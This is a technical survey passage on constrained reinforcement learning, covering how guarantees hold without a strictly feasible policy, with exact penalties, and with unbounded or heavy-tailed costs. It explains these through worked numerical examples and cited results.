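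Their algorithm uses the score to reduce risk without giving up reward where possible. When the update that improves reward conflicts with the one that reduces risk, the algorithm removes the opposing parts of both. They proved that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each such update increases reward and reduces risk, and that the risk comes close to its minimum after finitely many updates. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the policy was safe from every state they evaluated, and its return averaged 1.05% below the optimum. The learned boundary of the feasible set matched the true one over most of the state space.

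Primal-dual methods can also use a separate multiplier for each starting state. In *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, a state counts as feasible if its optimal multiplier is finite. The learning algorithm considers multipliers only up to a maximum, so a feasible state that needs a higher one looks infeasible. A feasible state with no margin can also have a diverging multiplier, so the test is most reliable away from the boundary of the feasible set.

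Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to output the multiplier for each state. This introduces new errors: a high multiplier at a dangerous state can spread to nearby safe states, and later training can erase multipliers that are still needed. They add a squared penalty that takes effect as soon as a violation occurs, and train the network toward a calculated target for each state. They cap the strength of the penalty to keep gradients from exploding, but the multipliers themselves are uncapped and would still grow at infeasible states. Their convergence proof starts from an optimal multiplier function, so it does not cover problems in which some starting states are infeasible.

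## Guarantees that do not need a strictly feasible policy

When some policy is feasible but none has a margin, a learner can still get close to the best feasible reward if it is allowed to exceed the budget slightly. The simplest way is to relax the budget, but the Lagrange multiplier may then need a very high cap. Algorithms that never update a multiplier avoid this problem. With finitely many states and actions, some of them keep both regret and total violation over T episodes to order √T, regardless of the margin.

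### Relaxing the budget slightly

In their reply to the reviewers of the zero-duality-gap paper, Paternain and colleagues defended Slater's condition by pointing out that an arbitrarily small relaxation makes any feasible policy strictly feasible. Indeed, if V_c(π) ≤ d, then π has a margin of at least ε under the budget d + ε. But ε may also be the largest margin any policy has, and the usual bound on the multiplier is then the largest possible difference in reward divided by ε.

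In their analysis of long-run averages, Wei and colleagues loosen the budget by ε/4 for the relaxed target. Sampling error and the error from replacing the long-run average with a discounted sum can each use up ε/16 of this, leaving a margin of at least ε/8. That margin limits the optimal multiplier to 9/ε. Their algorithm searches up to twice that value, 18/ε, and the number of multiplier updates can reach about 20,000/ε⁴.

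| Allowed excess ε | Cap on the multiplier | Multiplier updates, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 180 | 200 million |
| 0.01 | 1,800 | 2 trillion |

Each update solves an ordinary Markov decision process on the estimated model, so the main drawback of relaxation is the extra computation. For the zero-violation target with a known margin ζ, the cap is 8/ζ, which does not depend on ε and equals 80 when ζ = 0.1.

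The optimal multiplier of the relaxed problem can be far below the cap. In the earlier example with a third action (reward 0.5, cost 0.1001), the smallest optimal multiplier at d = 0.1 is 5,000. Relaxing the budget by 0.01 lowers the multiplier to about 0.56 and raises the best reward from 0 to about 0.51, because the third action now fits within the budget. A small relaxation can therefore change the best policy completely while barely changing the cost.

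Relaxation does not help if the policy's cost must not exceed d. Tightening the budget to d − ε and then relaxing it by ε still requires a strictly feasible policy, because any policy that meets d − ε has a margin of at least ε at d. The lower bounds for the zero-violation target also apply here, so meeting that target still requires many samples when the margin is small.

### Bounded multipliers without a margin

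Linear programming duality guarantees a finite optimal multiplier for feasible finite problems, but the set of optimal multipliers can still be unbounded. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2019) assumes that this set is bounded instead of deriving a bound from a strict feasibility margin. The paper studies repeated decisions from a convex set, where the objective can change arbitrarily from round to round and the constraints vary randomly around fixed averages.

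Because the objective keeps changing, there is no single optimal multiplier. Wei, Yu and Neely therefore average the objective over windows of √T rounds. They assume that the problem for each window has at least one optimal multiplier, and that one number B bounds the optimal multipliers for all windows.

The condition works because it makes the dual function D(λ) rise steadily away from its minimum. There are positive constants c_0 and ℓ_0 such that, whenever λ is at least ℓ_0 away from the set Λ* of optimal multipliers,

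D(λ) − min D ≥ c_0 · (distance from λ to Λ*).

The proof of this error-bound condition starts with the points at distance ℓ_0 from Λ*. Since Λ* is bounded, these points form a closed and bounded set, so D exceeds its minimum by at least some fixed amount on all of them. Because D is convex, it must keep rising at least as fast farther out. When the algorithm's multiplier drifts too far from Λ*, the updates over the next √T rounds therefore pull it back on average. This limits the multiplier and hence the total violation. Regret and violation are then both of order √T.

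In the two-action example with d = 0.2,

D(λ) = 0.1λ + max(0, 1 − 0.9λ).

To the right of its minimum at 10/9, D rises with slope 0.1, which is the Slater constant. At d = 0.1, D is flat to the right of 10/9, so every multiplier of at least 10/9 is optimal, and the condition fails.

A CMDP is a convex problem in its occupancy measures, so if all its constraints are inequalities, the set of optimal multipliers is bounded only when Slater's condition holds. For such problems, Wei, Yu and Neely's condition therefore implies that a strictly feasible policy exists.

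The condition adds something new when some constraints are equalities. Suppose the expected cost must be exactly 0.2. Earlier, we represented this equality with two nonnegative multipliers, which could grow together without limit. Wei, Yu and Neely use a single multiplier that can be positive or negative. Its only optimal value is 10/9, and D rises on both sides of that value. The condition holds here even though no policy is strictly feasible.

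They also state that, in problems with only equalities where the decision is a set of probabilities, the condition holds if the equalities are linearly independent of one another and of the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Linear independence is not enough. If the expected cost in the two-action example must be exactly 0.1, the equality passes this test, but every multiplier from 10/9 upward is optimal. The test must also require a feasible policy that gives every action a positive probability. Such a policy exists for a target of 0.2 but not for 0.1, which can be met only by always taking the careful action.

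Wei, Yu and Neely tested their algorithm on a simulated data center with five clusters of ten servers, using real electricity prices from New York. One constraint required the servers to keep up with incoming jobs on average. Four equalities fixed how much of an internal budget each part of the center used: 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. The algorithm spent about as much on electricity as the best fixed allocation chosen with hindsight, and less than an existing scheduling method. The four shares add up to 100%, so one equality is redundant and the problem as written has an unbounded set of optimal multipliers. Removing any one equality leaves three linearly independent ones and does not change the problem.

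Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, extended the condition to CMDPs with unknown transition probabilities. They proved regret and constraint violation bounds of order HS√(AT), with H steps per episode, S states and A actions. Their assumption implies a strictly feasible policy because all their constraints are inequalities, although they describe it as weaker than Slater's condition. A practical advantage is that their step sizes can be set without a value for the margin. However, the bound on the multipliers grows as the error-bound constant shrinks, and with one constraint this constant cannot exceed the margin.

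### Optimistic feasible sets

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, remove the need for a margin by giving up multiplier updates altogether. Their learner plays T episodes with finitely many states and actions. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, and costs follow fixed but unknown distributions. After each episode, the algorithm does the following:

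1. For each state and action, it averages the costs observed so far to get an estimate ĉ(s, a).
2. It subtracts a confidence bonus b(s, a), which shrinks like 1/√N after N visits. With high probability, ĉ − b is at most the true cost everywhere.
3. It works out which transition probabilities are consistent with the data.
4. It forms the set of occupancy measures that are possible under such transition probabilities and that stay within budget when the cost is ĉ − b.
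5. It moves from its current occupancy measure toward higher reward without leaving this set, and plays the resulting policy in the next episode.

A truly feasible policy stays within budget at the lower cost ĉ − b, so with high probability the set contains every feasible policy in every episode. The best feasible policy is then always available for comparison, and a standard analysis of step 5 gives regret of order √T.

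The algorithm's policy can exceed the true budget, but only because of estimation errors. The true cost is at most ĉ + b, so cost errors add at most 2b(s, a) for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. Errors in the transition probabilities add a term that shrinks at a similar rate.

In the two-action example with d = 0.1, suppose the estimated costs are exact and both bonuses are 0.05. The algorithm then allows any policy with 0.05 + 0.9p ≤ 0.1. The largest allowed p is about 0.056, and the policy with that p has a true cost of 0.15. Once the bonuses fall to 0.005, an allowed policy's true cost can exceed d by at most 0.005.

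Bonuses for rare actions shrink slowly, but a policy that seldom plays an action also seldom incurs its bonus. Over n visits to one state and action, the bonuses add up to a multiple of

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≤ 2√n.

Adding over all states and actions gives a total violation of order √T. No division by a margin occurs anywhere in the argument.

The bound covers positive violation, which adds up each episode's excess over the budget without subtracting the unused budget of other episodes. At d = 0.2, eight careful episodes and one fast one have a positive violation of 0.8, but the violation would be 0 if low-cost episodes could offset high-cost ones. An earlier primal-dual algorithm from the same group bounded only this weaker measure. Its bounds on regret and violation were of order √T/ρ² with a margin of ρ, or T^(3/4) without one. For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(3/4) is about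 32,000.

The √T bound on total violation can't be improved much. By the earlier lower bound, any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly must have regret that depends on the margin.

Stradi and colleagues compared their algorithm with two earlier ones in synthetic environments with fixed distributions. OptCMDP, which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta introduced in 2020, solves an optimistic linear program before each episode. It already achieved √T regret and positive violation without a margin when both rewards and costs follow fixed distributions. The other, a primal-dual method, requires a margin for its guarantee. The new algorithm had about the same regret as OptCMDP and less than the primal-dual method, and its violation was clearly lower than that of both. These tests support the theory in small problems but do not show how the method performs in large ones.

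The proof's constants are large. With 100 states (counting each step's states separately), 5 actions, one constraint and the paper's confidence parameter δ = 0.001, the bound on positive violation falls below the largest possible violation only after about 1.1 billion episodes, and the regret bound becomes informative only after about 9 trillion. Actual performance is probably much better, but a bound that does not depend on the margin can still be too loose to be useful.

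The method also needs a table of all states and actions, and it has to optimize over occupancy measures after every episode.

An optimistic set can also show that a problem is infeasible, and much more clearly than a rising multiplier would. At d = 0.05, even the careful action is 0.05 over budget. If that action's estimated cost is accurate, the set becomes empty as soon as the action's bonus falls below 0.05. In a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.001, this happens after about 18,000 plays of that action.

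### Constraints that change arbitrarily

A margin matters again if the costs can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that in this setting no algorithm can guarantee that average regret and average violation both shrink to zero, even with a single state.

Stradi and colleagues adapt the cost estimates to this case. While total violation stays below a threshold of order √T, the algorithm uses plain averages of past costs. Above the threshold, it gives recent costs more weight, so the set of allowed policies adjusts to them faster. Total violation stays of order √T whether or not a strictly feasible policy exists, although low-cost episodes can now offset high-cost ones.

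The reward guarantee is weaker. It compares the learner with only a fraction

α = ρ/(1 + ρ)

of the best reward achievable without constraints. Here ρ is a strict kind of margin. Some policy must use only actions whose cost stays at least ρ below the limit in every state it visits and in every episode. With ρ = 0.1, the fraction α is about 9%, and even the maximum of ρ = 1 gives only 50%. With ρ = 0, the guarantee allows the learner to earn nothing.

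### Switching between reward and cost

Optimistic sets are impractical when there are too many states to list. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses a simpler rule that works with any standard policy optimizer. In each round, the algorithm estimates the expected costs of the current policy. If every estimate is at most its budget plus a tolerance τ, it takes one step to increase reward. Otherwise, it takes one step to reduce a cost that is too high. At the end, it picks a policy at random from those at which it took a reward step.

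The cost steps are the same as the recovery steps discussed for infeasible problems. Xu and colleagues proved that when some policy is feasible, the reward shortfall and the violation both shrink at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. The result covers both finite problems and function approximation, where the number of states can be infinite, and it does not require the initial policy to be feasible.

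The tolerance does the work of a margin. Assume exact cost estimates and steps by natural policy gradient, and let π* be the best feasible policy. With a suitable step size, the standard analysis of these steps gives

(sum of V_r(π*) − V_r(π_t) over reward steps) + (sum of V_c(π_t) − V_c(π*) over cost steps) ≤ K√T,

where K depends on the ranges of rewards and costs. At each cost step, V_c(π_t) is above d + τ, while V_c(π*) is at most d. Each cost step therefore adds more than τ to the left-hand side. If τ = 2K/√T, the T rounds cannot all be cost steps, because these would add up to more than 2K√T.

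If at least half the rounds are reward steps, their average shortfall is at most 2K/√T, because the cost steps only add positive amounts. If fewer than half are reward steps, the cost steps alone add more than K√T, so the sum over reward steps is negative. The recorded policies then earn more on average than π*, which is possible because they may exceed the budget by τ. The argument uses bounded rewards and costs and one feasible policy, which need not be strictly feasible.

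With d = 0.1 and τ = 0.01 in the two-action example, the algorithm takes reward steps until the probability of playing fast passes 0.011 and then switches back and forth around that value. Reducing τ to 0.001 requires about 100 times as many rounds. At d = 0.05, the algorithm never takes a reward step, so it has no policy to return.

Xu and colleagues report that their method outperformed primal-dual baselines in experiments and that its performance changed little over a wide range of tolerances. They attribute part of the advantage to how quickly the switching rule returns to maximizing reward. It does so as soon as the policy is back within budget, while a multiplier can take many updates to fall, leaving the agent too cautious in the meantime.

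Avoiding multipliers also helps when the duality gap is not zero. Ma, Chen and colleagues study robust constrained reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to perform well under the worst of several possible models of the environment. They show that strong duality generally fails in this setting, so a primal-dual method may not find the best feasible policy. They propose a method without multipliers.

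### Exact penalties

A penalty method charges the agent only for the part of the cost above the budget. In its exact form, it chooses a fixed weight κ and maximizes

V_r(π) − κ max(0, V_c(π) − d).

The Lagrangian also adds reward for staying under budget, which this penalty does not do. In the two-action example with d = 0.2, if the multiplier is 1.2, slightly above the optimal 10/9, always playing careful maximizes the Lagrangian but earns no reward. An exact penalty with κ = 1.2 or higher has its maximum at the correct mixture, p = 1/9.

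*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a theorem that the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal policies if κ is at least the largest optimal multiplier among the constraints, but κ has to be strictly larger. At κ = 10/9, always playing fast is infeasible but scores 1/9, the same as the best feasible policy. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) states the condition with a strict inequality.

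Both results assume a finite optimal multiplier, but the set of optimal multipliers need not be bounded. At d = 0.1, where no policy has a margin, any κ above 10/9 makes always playing careful the only optimal policy. A large enough κ is hard to find because the usual upper bound on the multiplier depends on a known margin.

A weight below the threshold still gives a useful guarantee. Let π_κ be a policy that maximizes the penalized objective, x the amount by which it exceeds the budget, and R the largest possible difference in reward. The policy π_κ scores at least as well as the best feasible policy π*, so

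V_r(π_κ) − κx ≥ V_r(π*), and therefore x ≤ R/κ.

The policy π_κ thus earns at least as much as π* and exceeds the budget by at most R/κ. This guarantee needs only bounded rewards and one feasible policy. To keep the excess to at most ε, the engineer can set κ = R/ε, which has the same order as the multiplier bound after relaxing the budget by ε. In the example with three actions, κ = 100 is far below the threshold of 5,000, but the policy exceeds the budget by only 0.0001.

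In the earlier continuous problem with reward a, cost a² and a budget of 0, no finite penalty weight κ gives the exact solution, but at κ = 100 the cost exceeds the budget by only 0.000025.

Smooth penalties have this limitation much more often. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a quadratic penalty typically matches the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity. In the two-action example with d = 0.2, a penalty of κ times the squared excess leaves the policy over the limit by 0.56/κ. The quadratic penalty is almost flat near the limit, so a slight excess always adds more reward than penalty.

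*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes a similar effect in language models, where the constraint limits the KL divergence between the mix of perspectives in a model's responses and a target mix. If the limit is positive, a policy that matches the target exactly is strictly feasible, and a finite penalty gives the same optimum as the constraint. If the limit is zero, a finite penalty is generally not enough to give that optimum.

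Exact penalties are harder to optimize because their slope changes abruptly at the limit. With κ = 100 in the two-action example, the objective rises with slope 1 while the policy is within the limit and falls with slope 89 beyond it. *CSPO* warns that large penalty weights can make gradient estimates noisier and policies too conservative.

The gradient of a penalty depends on both the size of the excess and the gradient of the cost, and estimating both from the same few random runs can also introduce bias. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that earlier methods avoided this bias by assuming deterministic constraints, using extra samples, or tracking estimates over time. It uses a quadratic penalty for its main method but finds the exact penalty easier to analyze when the problem itself is not smooth.

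The exactness results also assume that the optimizer finds the best policy for the chosen weight, and training a neural network does not guarantee this.

### The guarantees compared

In the table, ε is the allowed excess, τ the tolerance, κ the penalty weight and R the largest possible difference in reward.

| Approach | Condition | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the budget by a fraction of ε | A feasible policy | Reward within ε of the best feasible policy's; excess at most ε | Multiplier cap of 18/ε and up to about 20,000/ε⁴ updates for long-run averages |
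| Assume bounded multipliers | Bounded sets of optimal multipliers; with inequalities only, this implies a margin | Regret and violation of order √T | Constants that grow as the error-bound constant shrinks |
| Optimistic feasible set, fixed cost distributions | A feasible policy; finitely many states and actions | Regret and positive violation of order √T | Violations during learning; an optimization over occupancy measures after every episode |
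| Optimistic feasible set, arbitrary costs | A margin ρ in every episode, for the reward guarantee only | Violation of order √T; regret of order √T against a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward | No useful reward guarantee when ρ = 0 |
| Switch between reward and cost steps | A feasible policy | Reward shortfall and violation of order 1/√T | Excess of about τ; a random choice among stored policies |
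| Exact penalty above the threshold | A finite optimal multiplier below κ | The same optimal policies as the constrained problem | Unknown threshold; steep gradients |
| Exact penalty with any weight | A feasible policy; bounded rewards | At least the best feasible reward; excess at most R/κ | A weight of R/ε to keep the excess below ε |

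## Unbounded and heavy-tailed rewards: what breaks and what replaces the bound

Most methods that work without a strictly feasible policy still assume that rewards and costs are bounded. This assumption can fail in two ways. The average reward or cost can grow without limit across states, as in a queue whose cost is the number of waiting jobs. This can make a policy's value infinite, and the usual remedy is a bound that grows with the state. Individual observations can also be heavy-tailed around bounded averages, as with insurance claims that are usually small and occasionally enormous. Every policy's value is then still finite, but the averages are harder to learn, so more robust ways of averaging are needed.

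### Two ways to lose the bound

Suppose an investor's wealth starts at 1 and grows by 5% per step, and the reward at each step equals the wealth. The discounted reward at step t is (1.05γ)^t. With γ = 0.95, these rewards add up to 400. With γ = 0.96, each discounted reward is larger than the one before, so the value is infinite. An algorithm cannot rank two policies that have infinite value. If reward and cost are both infinite, the Lagrangian is undefined. Growth can also invalidate the step in the duality proof that moves the expectation inside the sum over time.

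For heavy tails, take a single state in which the cost of each decision follows a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 1.5. The cost exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) for every x above 1. Its mean is 3 and its variance is infinite. (With a tail index of 1 or less, the mean would be infinite too, and no budget on expected cost could hold.)

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, V_r and V_c depend on such observations only through their means. The zero duality gap and the bound on the multiplier therefore still hold, with mean rewards and costs in place of the observed ones. Problems arise when an algorithm has to learn from the observations. Suppose the average cost is 3 and the budget is 3.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5, and a primal-dual method updates the multiplier λ after every decision with a step size of 0.01. A cost of 1,000 or more occurs about once in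 32,000 decisions and raises λ by about 10 or more. At the average cost, λ falls by only 0.005 per update, so undoing an increase of 10 takes about 2,000 updates.

| Part of the theory | Growth across states | Heavy tails around bounded means |
|---|---|---|
| Finite values | Can fail | Holds |
| Moving the expectation inside the sum | Can fail | Valid |
| Step sizes | No fixed size suits every state | One observation can move an estimate or multiplier very far |
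| Confidence intervals | No common range covers all states | The usual intervals are too narrow, and valid ones for a plain average are very wide |

### What clipping hides

The most common fix is clipping, which replaces every value above a cap b with b. For the Pareto cost, the mean after clipping is

3 − 2/√b.

At b = 100, the clipped mean is 2.8, even though clipping changes only one observation in a thousand. With a budget of 2.9, the policy appears to satisfy the constraint, but its true expected cost is 3.0. A primal-dual method would therefore lower the multiplier when it should raise it. More data would not help, because the average of the clipped costs converges to 2.8. The clipped mean exceeds a budget of 2.9 only if the cap is above 400, and a budget of 2.99 only if the cap is above 40,000.

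The chance that 1,000 past records contain no cost above 100 is about 37%, and an engineer with such records would see no harm in a cap of 100. The costs in such records average about 2.7.

Clipping distorts rewards in the same way. If the Pareto variable is a reward and the alternative is a steady reward of 2.9, an agent that clips rewards at 100 prefers the steady reward, even though the Pareto reward has a higher mean.

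A limit on a moment of the cost makes it possible to correct for the cap. Suppose the expected value of X^p is at most u for some p above 1. Whenever X exceeds b, X is at most X^p/b^(p − 1), so the part of the mean that comes from values above b is at most

u / b^(p − 1).

Adding this correction to the clipped mean gives a safe upper limit on the true mean. For the Pareto cost with p = 1.25, u is 6 and the correction at a cap of b = 100 is 1.9. The learner could then certify a budget of 4.7 but nothing lower. Reducing the correction to 0.1 requires a cap of about 13 million.

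The bias also depends on the policy, so an optimizer can exploit it. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2019) describes a problem in which the agent picks a whole number n, then receives n with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise. The expected total before discounting is 2 − 1/n. The paper uses this example to show that an optimal policy need not exist, since a larger n is always better.

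Suppose the same payment is a cost with a budget of 1.5, clipped at 100. The clipped mean is 1 + 99/n for n above 100, so it meets the budget for every n from 198 upward, even though the true mean is almost 2. An agent that earned more reward for larger n would learn to move its cost into rare events above the cap. Raising the cap only moves the problem to larger values of n.

Feinberg and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, as the cap rises, the expected amount above it shrinks to zero uniformly across all policies. If the probability of receiving n were 1/2^n instead of 1/n, this condition would hold, and the best choices would be n = 2 and n = 3, each worth 1.25.

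### Bounds that grow with the state

When rewards grow across states, a weighted bound can replace the fixed one. It uses a weight function w(s) that is at least 1 everywhere and satisfies two conditions for every state and action:

- |r(s, a)| ≤ M·w(s) and |c(s, a)| ≤ M·w(s) for some constant M.
- The expected weight of the next state is at most α·w(s), where α is a growth factor with γα < 1.

After t steps the expected weight is at most α^t w(s_0), so for every policy

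|V_r(π)| ≤ M w(s_0) (1 + γα + (γα)² + …) = M w(s_0) / (1 − γα).

The same bound applies to V_c. It also applies to the expected sum of absolute rewards, so we can move the expectation inside the sum. Setting w = 1 and α = 1 gives the ordinary bound for bounded rewards. In the investment example, w is the wealth and α = 1.05, so the condition holds for γ = 0.95 and fails for γ = 0.96.

For a queue with at most one arrival per step, a cost equal to its length s, and γ = 0.99, the obvious weight w(s) = s + 1 does not work. An empty queue has weight 1 and can have weight 2 one step later, so α would have to be 2 and γα would be 1.98.

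Adding a larger constant solves this. With w(s) = s + 1000, one arrival raises the weight by 1, which is at most 0.1% of it. So α = 1.001, γα = 0.99099 and M = 1. Starting from an empty queue, every policy has

V_c(π) ≤ 1000 / (1 − 0.99099) ≈ 111,000.

The queue grows fastest when a job arrives at every step and the server never finishes one, so its length after t steps is t. The true maximum of the discounted total is therefore 0.99/0.01² = 9,900, and the weighted bound is about 11 times too high. The best constant, 198, gives a bound of 39,600, still four times the true maximum. With a constant of 99 or less, γα is at least 1 and the method gives no bound.

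A loose bound widens the interval a primal-dual method would search for the multiplier, because the usual limit on the multiplier is a difference in reward divided by the margin. If the reward is minus the queue length and the constraint limits energy use with a margin of 10, the exact maximum gives λ* ≤ 990. The weight s + 1000 gives λ* ≤ 11,100, which makes the interval about 11 times as wide.

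### Optimal policies with unbounded costs

Feinberg and colleagues prove that constrained discounted problems have an optimal policy under one-sided versions of the weighted bound. Rewards must be at most w(s) and costs at least −w(s), so rewards can be arbitrarily negative and costs arbitrarily large. The theorem also requires the uniform condition on caps, a closed and bounded set of actions in each state, and some continuity of rewards, costs and transitions. At least one policy must be feasible and have a reward above minus infinity, but it need not be strictly feasible.

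One of their examples is a model of economic growth. The agent consumes part of a resource, and next year's stock is the square root of what is left. Consuming an amount a earns a reward of a − 1/a, which falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. The authorities require a minimum discounted sum of the logarithm of the stock. Neither the reward nor the logarithm is bounded above or below, but adding a large enough constant to the stock gives a suitable weight, as it did for the queue.

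With m constraints, some optimal policy randomizes among at most m + 1 actions in each state. If rewards and costs satisfy the two-sided weighted bound and no single state ever has positive probability, some deterministic policy is optimal, because random variation in the state can replace random choice of actions. For example, a policy could choose between two actions based on the last digits of a precise temperature reading.

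Guo and Song (2011), in *Discounted Continuous-Time Constrained Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces*, prove a similar existence result for systems that can change state at any moment. The rewards and costs can be unbounded both above and below. A limit on the average growth rate of w ensures that the system does not change state infinitely many times in a finite period.

Long-run averages need another approach because they have no discount factor to offset the growth. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, the paper that proves a zero duality gap without Slater's condition, requires costs to be "strictly unbounded". This means that for any level, the cost exceeds that level outside some closed and bounded set of states and actions. Queue length has this property because only finitely many lengths lie below any given number.

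Unbounded costs help here because a policy with a moderate average cost must spend nearly all its time in a limited set of states. For example, if the average queue length is 10, the queue can have 1,000 or more jobs at most 1% of the time, because otherwise those periods alone would push the average above 10. The paper proves that some combination of a fixed policy and a starting distribution is optimal for the constrained problem, but the policy's average cost may depend on the starting state.

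These existence and duality theorems show that the constrained problem is well-posed without a fixed bound, but they do not show how to learn a solution from data.

### Drift conditions in queues

Learning results for queues use a drift condition, which requires some function of the state to fall on average whenever that function is large. In the standard single-server queue, for example, jobs arrive at random at rate ρ per unit of time and a busy server finishes them at rate 1, so ρ is the load.

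When s jobs are present, an arrival raises s² by 2s + 1 and a departure lowers it by 2s − 1. The average rate of change is therefore

ρ(2s + 1) − (2s − 1) = −2(1 − ρ)s + ρ + 1,

or ρ when the queue is empty. For loads below 1, s² falls on average once the queue is long enough. In the long run its average change is zero, and the server is busy a share ρ of the time. So 2(1 − ρ) times the mean length equals 2ρ, and

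mean length = ρ / (1 − ρ).

The mean length is 9 at a load of 0.90 and 19 at a load of 0.95. Suppose the constraint limits the mean length to 10. At a load of 0.90 the margin is 1, and about 1% more arrivals use it up. At 0.95 the mean length is 90% over the limit, and no policy can meet the constraint if the server already runs at full speed and has to accept every job. A bound on the mean length that was valid at 0.90 is also too low at 0.95.

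Clipping would also hide this violation. At a load of 0.95, a monitoring system that recorded every length above 14 as 14 would report a mean of 9.7.

*Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues, 2024) uses a drift condition to analyze natural policy gradient in queues of unlimited length. In each state, natural policy gradient multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η Q), where η is the step size and Q is the action's estimated relative long-run cost.

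In queueing problems, Q can grow like the square of the queue length, because doubling a backlog roughly doubles both the time it takes to clear and the average queue length during that time. A fixed step size has to be small enough for the largest Q, so a buffer of 1,000 jobs needs steps 10,000 times smaller than a buffer of 10. With an unlimited buffer, no positive fixed step size is small enough.

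Murthy and colleagues therefore let the step size shrink with the state, roughly like 1/s², so that the policy still changes quickly where the queue is short. Their drift condition requires a function f and constants κ > 0 and g such that, for every policy,

expected change in f(s)² ≤ −κ · (largest cost in state s) + g.

This limits every policy's average cost over time to g/κ. The proof also requires that f change by a limited amount per step and that the agent can reach any low-cost state from any other within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. Under these conditions, the average excess cost over T updates is at most of order 1/√T, plus a term for errors in estimating Q. The constants do not depend on the number of states. In simulated cloud-computing tasks, the new step sizes led to much faster convergence than a fixed one.

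The condition must hold for every policy the algorithm might try, including one that never serves a long queue. It can hold if customers give up waiting, since more of them leave as the queue grows. When it doesn't hold, Murthy and colleagues mix the learned policy with MaxWeight, a known rule that keeps such systems stable by favoring long queues. For example, the learned policy might have full control up to a total length of 100, while at 1,000 the system follows MaxWeight 90% of the time. This gives up some performance at long queue lengths in return for stability.

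In *RL-QN*, Liu, Xie and Modiano (2020) learn a model and a policy for a version of the system in which each queue holds at most U jobs. Their algorithm uses the learned policy while queues are short and a known stabilizing policy when they are long. They prove that the gap between the algorithm's average queue length and the best possible one shrinks like a polynomial in U divided by an exponential in U. This is because long queues become exponentially rare as U grows, while the extra backlog each time they occur grows only polynomially. In simulated server allocation, routing and switching, the gap also shrank as U increased.

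A cutoff works well for the single-server queue but badly for heavy tails, because the queue's contribution to the mean from above the cutoff shrinks much faster as the cutoff rises. At a load of 0.95, the mean queue length is 19. Lengths of 100 or more contribute 0.70 to that mean, and lengths of 200 or more contribute only 0.008. The Pareto cost has a mean of 3, to which values above 100 contribute 0.30 and values above 200 still contribute 0.21.

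Neither queueing algorithm has a constraint budget. For a fixed multiplier and a bounded reward, adding the queue length to the objective gives another cost of the kind Murthy and colleagues study, so their method could serve as the policy step of a primal-dual algorithm. The multiplier update would still need a separate analysis, because standard proofs assume that constraint violations are bounded.

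### Estimating a heavy-tailed mean

Methods for heavy-tailed observations replace the bound with a limit on a moment. They assume that the expected value of |X|^p is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2, where p = 2 means finite variance. The Pareto cost with tail index 1.5 satisfies this condition for every p between 1 and 1.5, excluding the endpoints.

The plain average still converges to the mean, but its confidence intervals can be much wider than for bounded rewards. When the rewards are only known to have finite variance, the error exceeded with probability δ after n observations can be of order √(1/(δn)), compared with √(ln(1/δ)/n) for bounded rewards. At δ = one in a million, the factors multiplying 1/√n are 1,000 and about 3.7.

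A learning algorithm needs a small δ because its intervals have to hold for every state and action throughout training. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) shows that an optimistic algorithm that uses plain averages can end up exploring at random. As δ shrinks over time, the valid intervals can widen even as data accumulates. With p = 1.5 and δ = 1/n, they grow like the cube root of n, and eventually they are too wide to rule out any action as the best.

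They consider two estimators that avoid this. The truncated mean sets an observation to zero if its size exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with the number of observations t:

(u t / ln(1/δ))^(1/p), where u limits the expected value of |X|^p.

For the Pareto cost with p = 1.25, u = 6 and δ = 0.001, it develops as follows:

| Observation number | Threshold | Part of the mean above the threshold |
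|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 56,000 | 0.01 |

Unlike the bias from a fixed cap, this bias shrinks toward zero as data accumulates.

The second estimator, the median of means, splits the observations into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of these averages. One huge observation affects only one block's average. With 40 blocks, the median can be badly wrong only if at least 20 of the averages are. If each average is badly wrong with probability 1/4, this happens with probability about 0.06%. More blocks reduce this probability, but they make each block smaller and its average less accurate.

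With either estimator, the error is at most of order

(ln(1/δ)/n)^((p − 1)/p).

At p = 2 this is the familiar rate for bounded variables. Below 2, accuracy improves more slowly:

| Moment p | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth | T^(1/p) for T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as much | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times as much | 10,000 |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times as much | 63,000 |
| 1.1 | 100 billion times as much | 285,000 |

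The last column gives the order of the regret after a million steps.

The truncated mean processes each observation only once, but its error depends on the moment around zero, so it is less accurate when the mean is far from zero. The median of means avoids this problem because its error depends only on the spread around the mean, but it requires more computation and has to store the observations.

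Truncation and the median of means both tend to underestimate a cost that is never negative and has a long upper tail. Truncation removes only large costs, and most blocks in the median of means contain too few of the largest ones. An underestimated cost makes a policy look safer than it is, so a safety guarantee must use the estimate plus its error bound.

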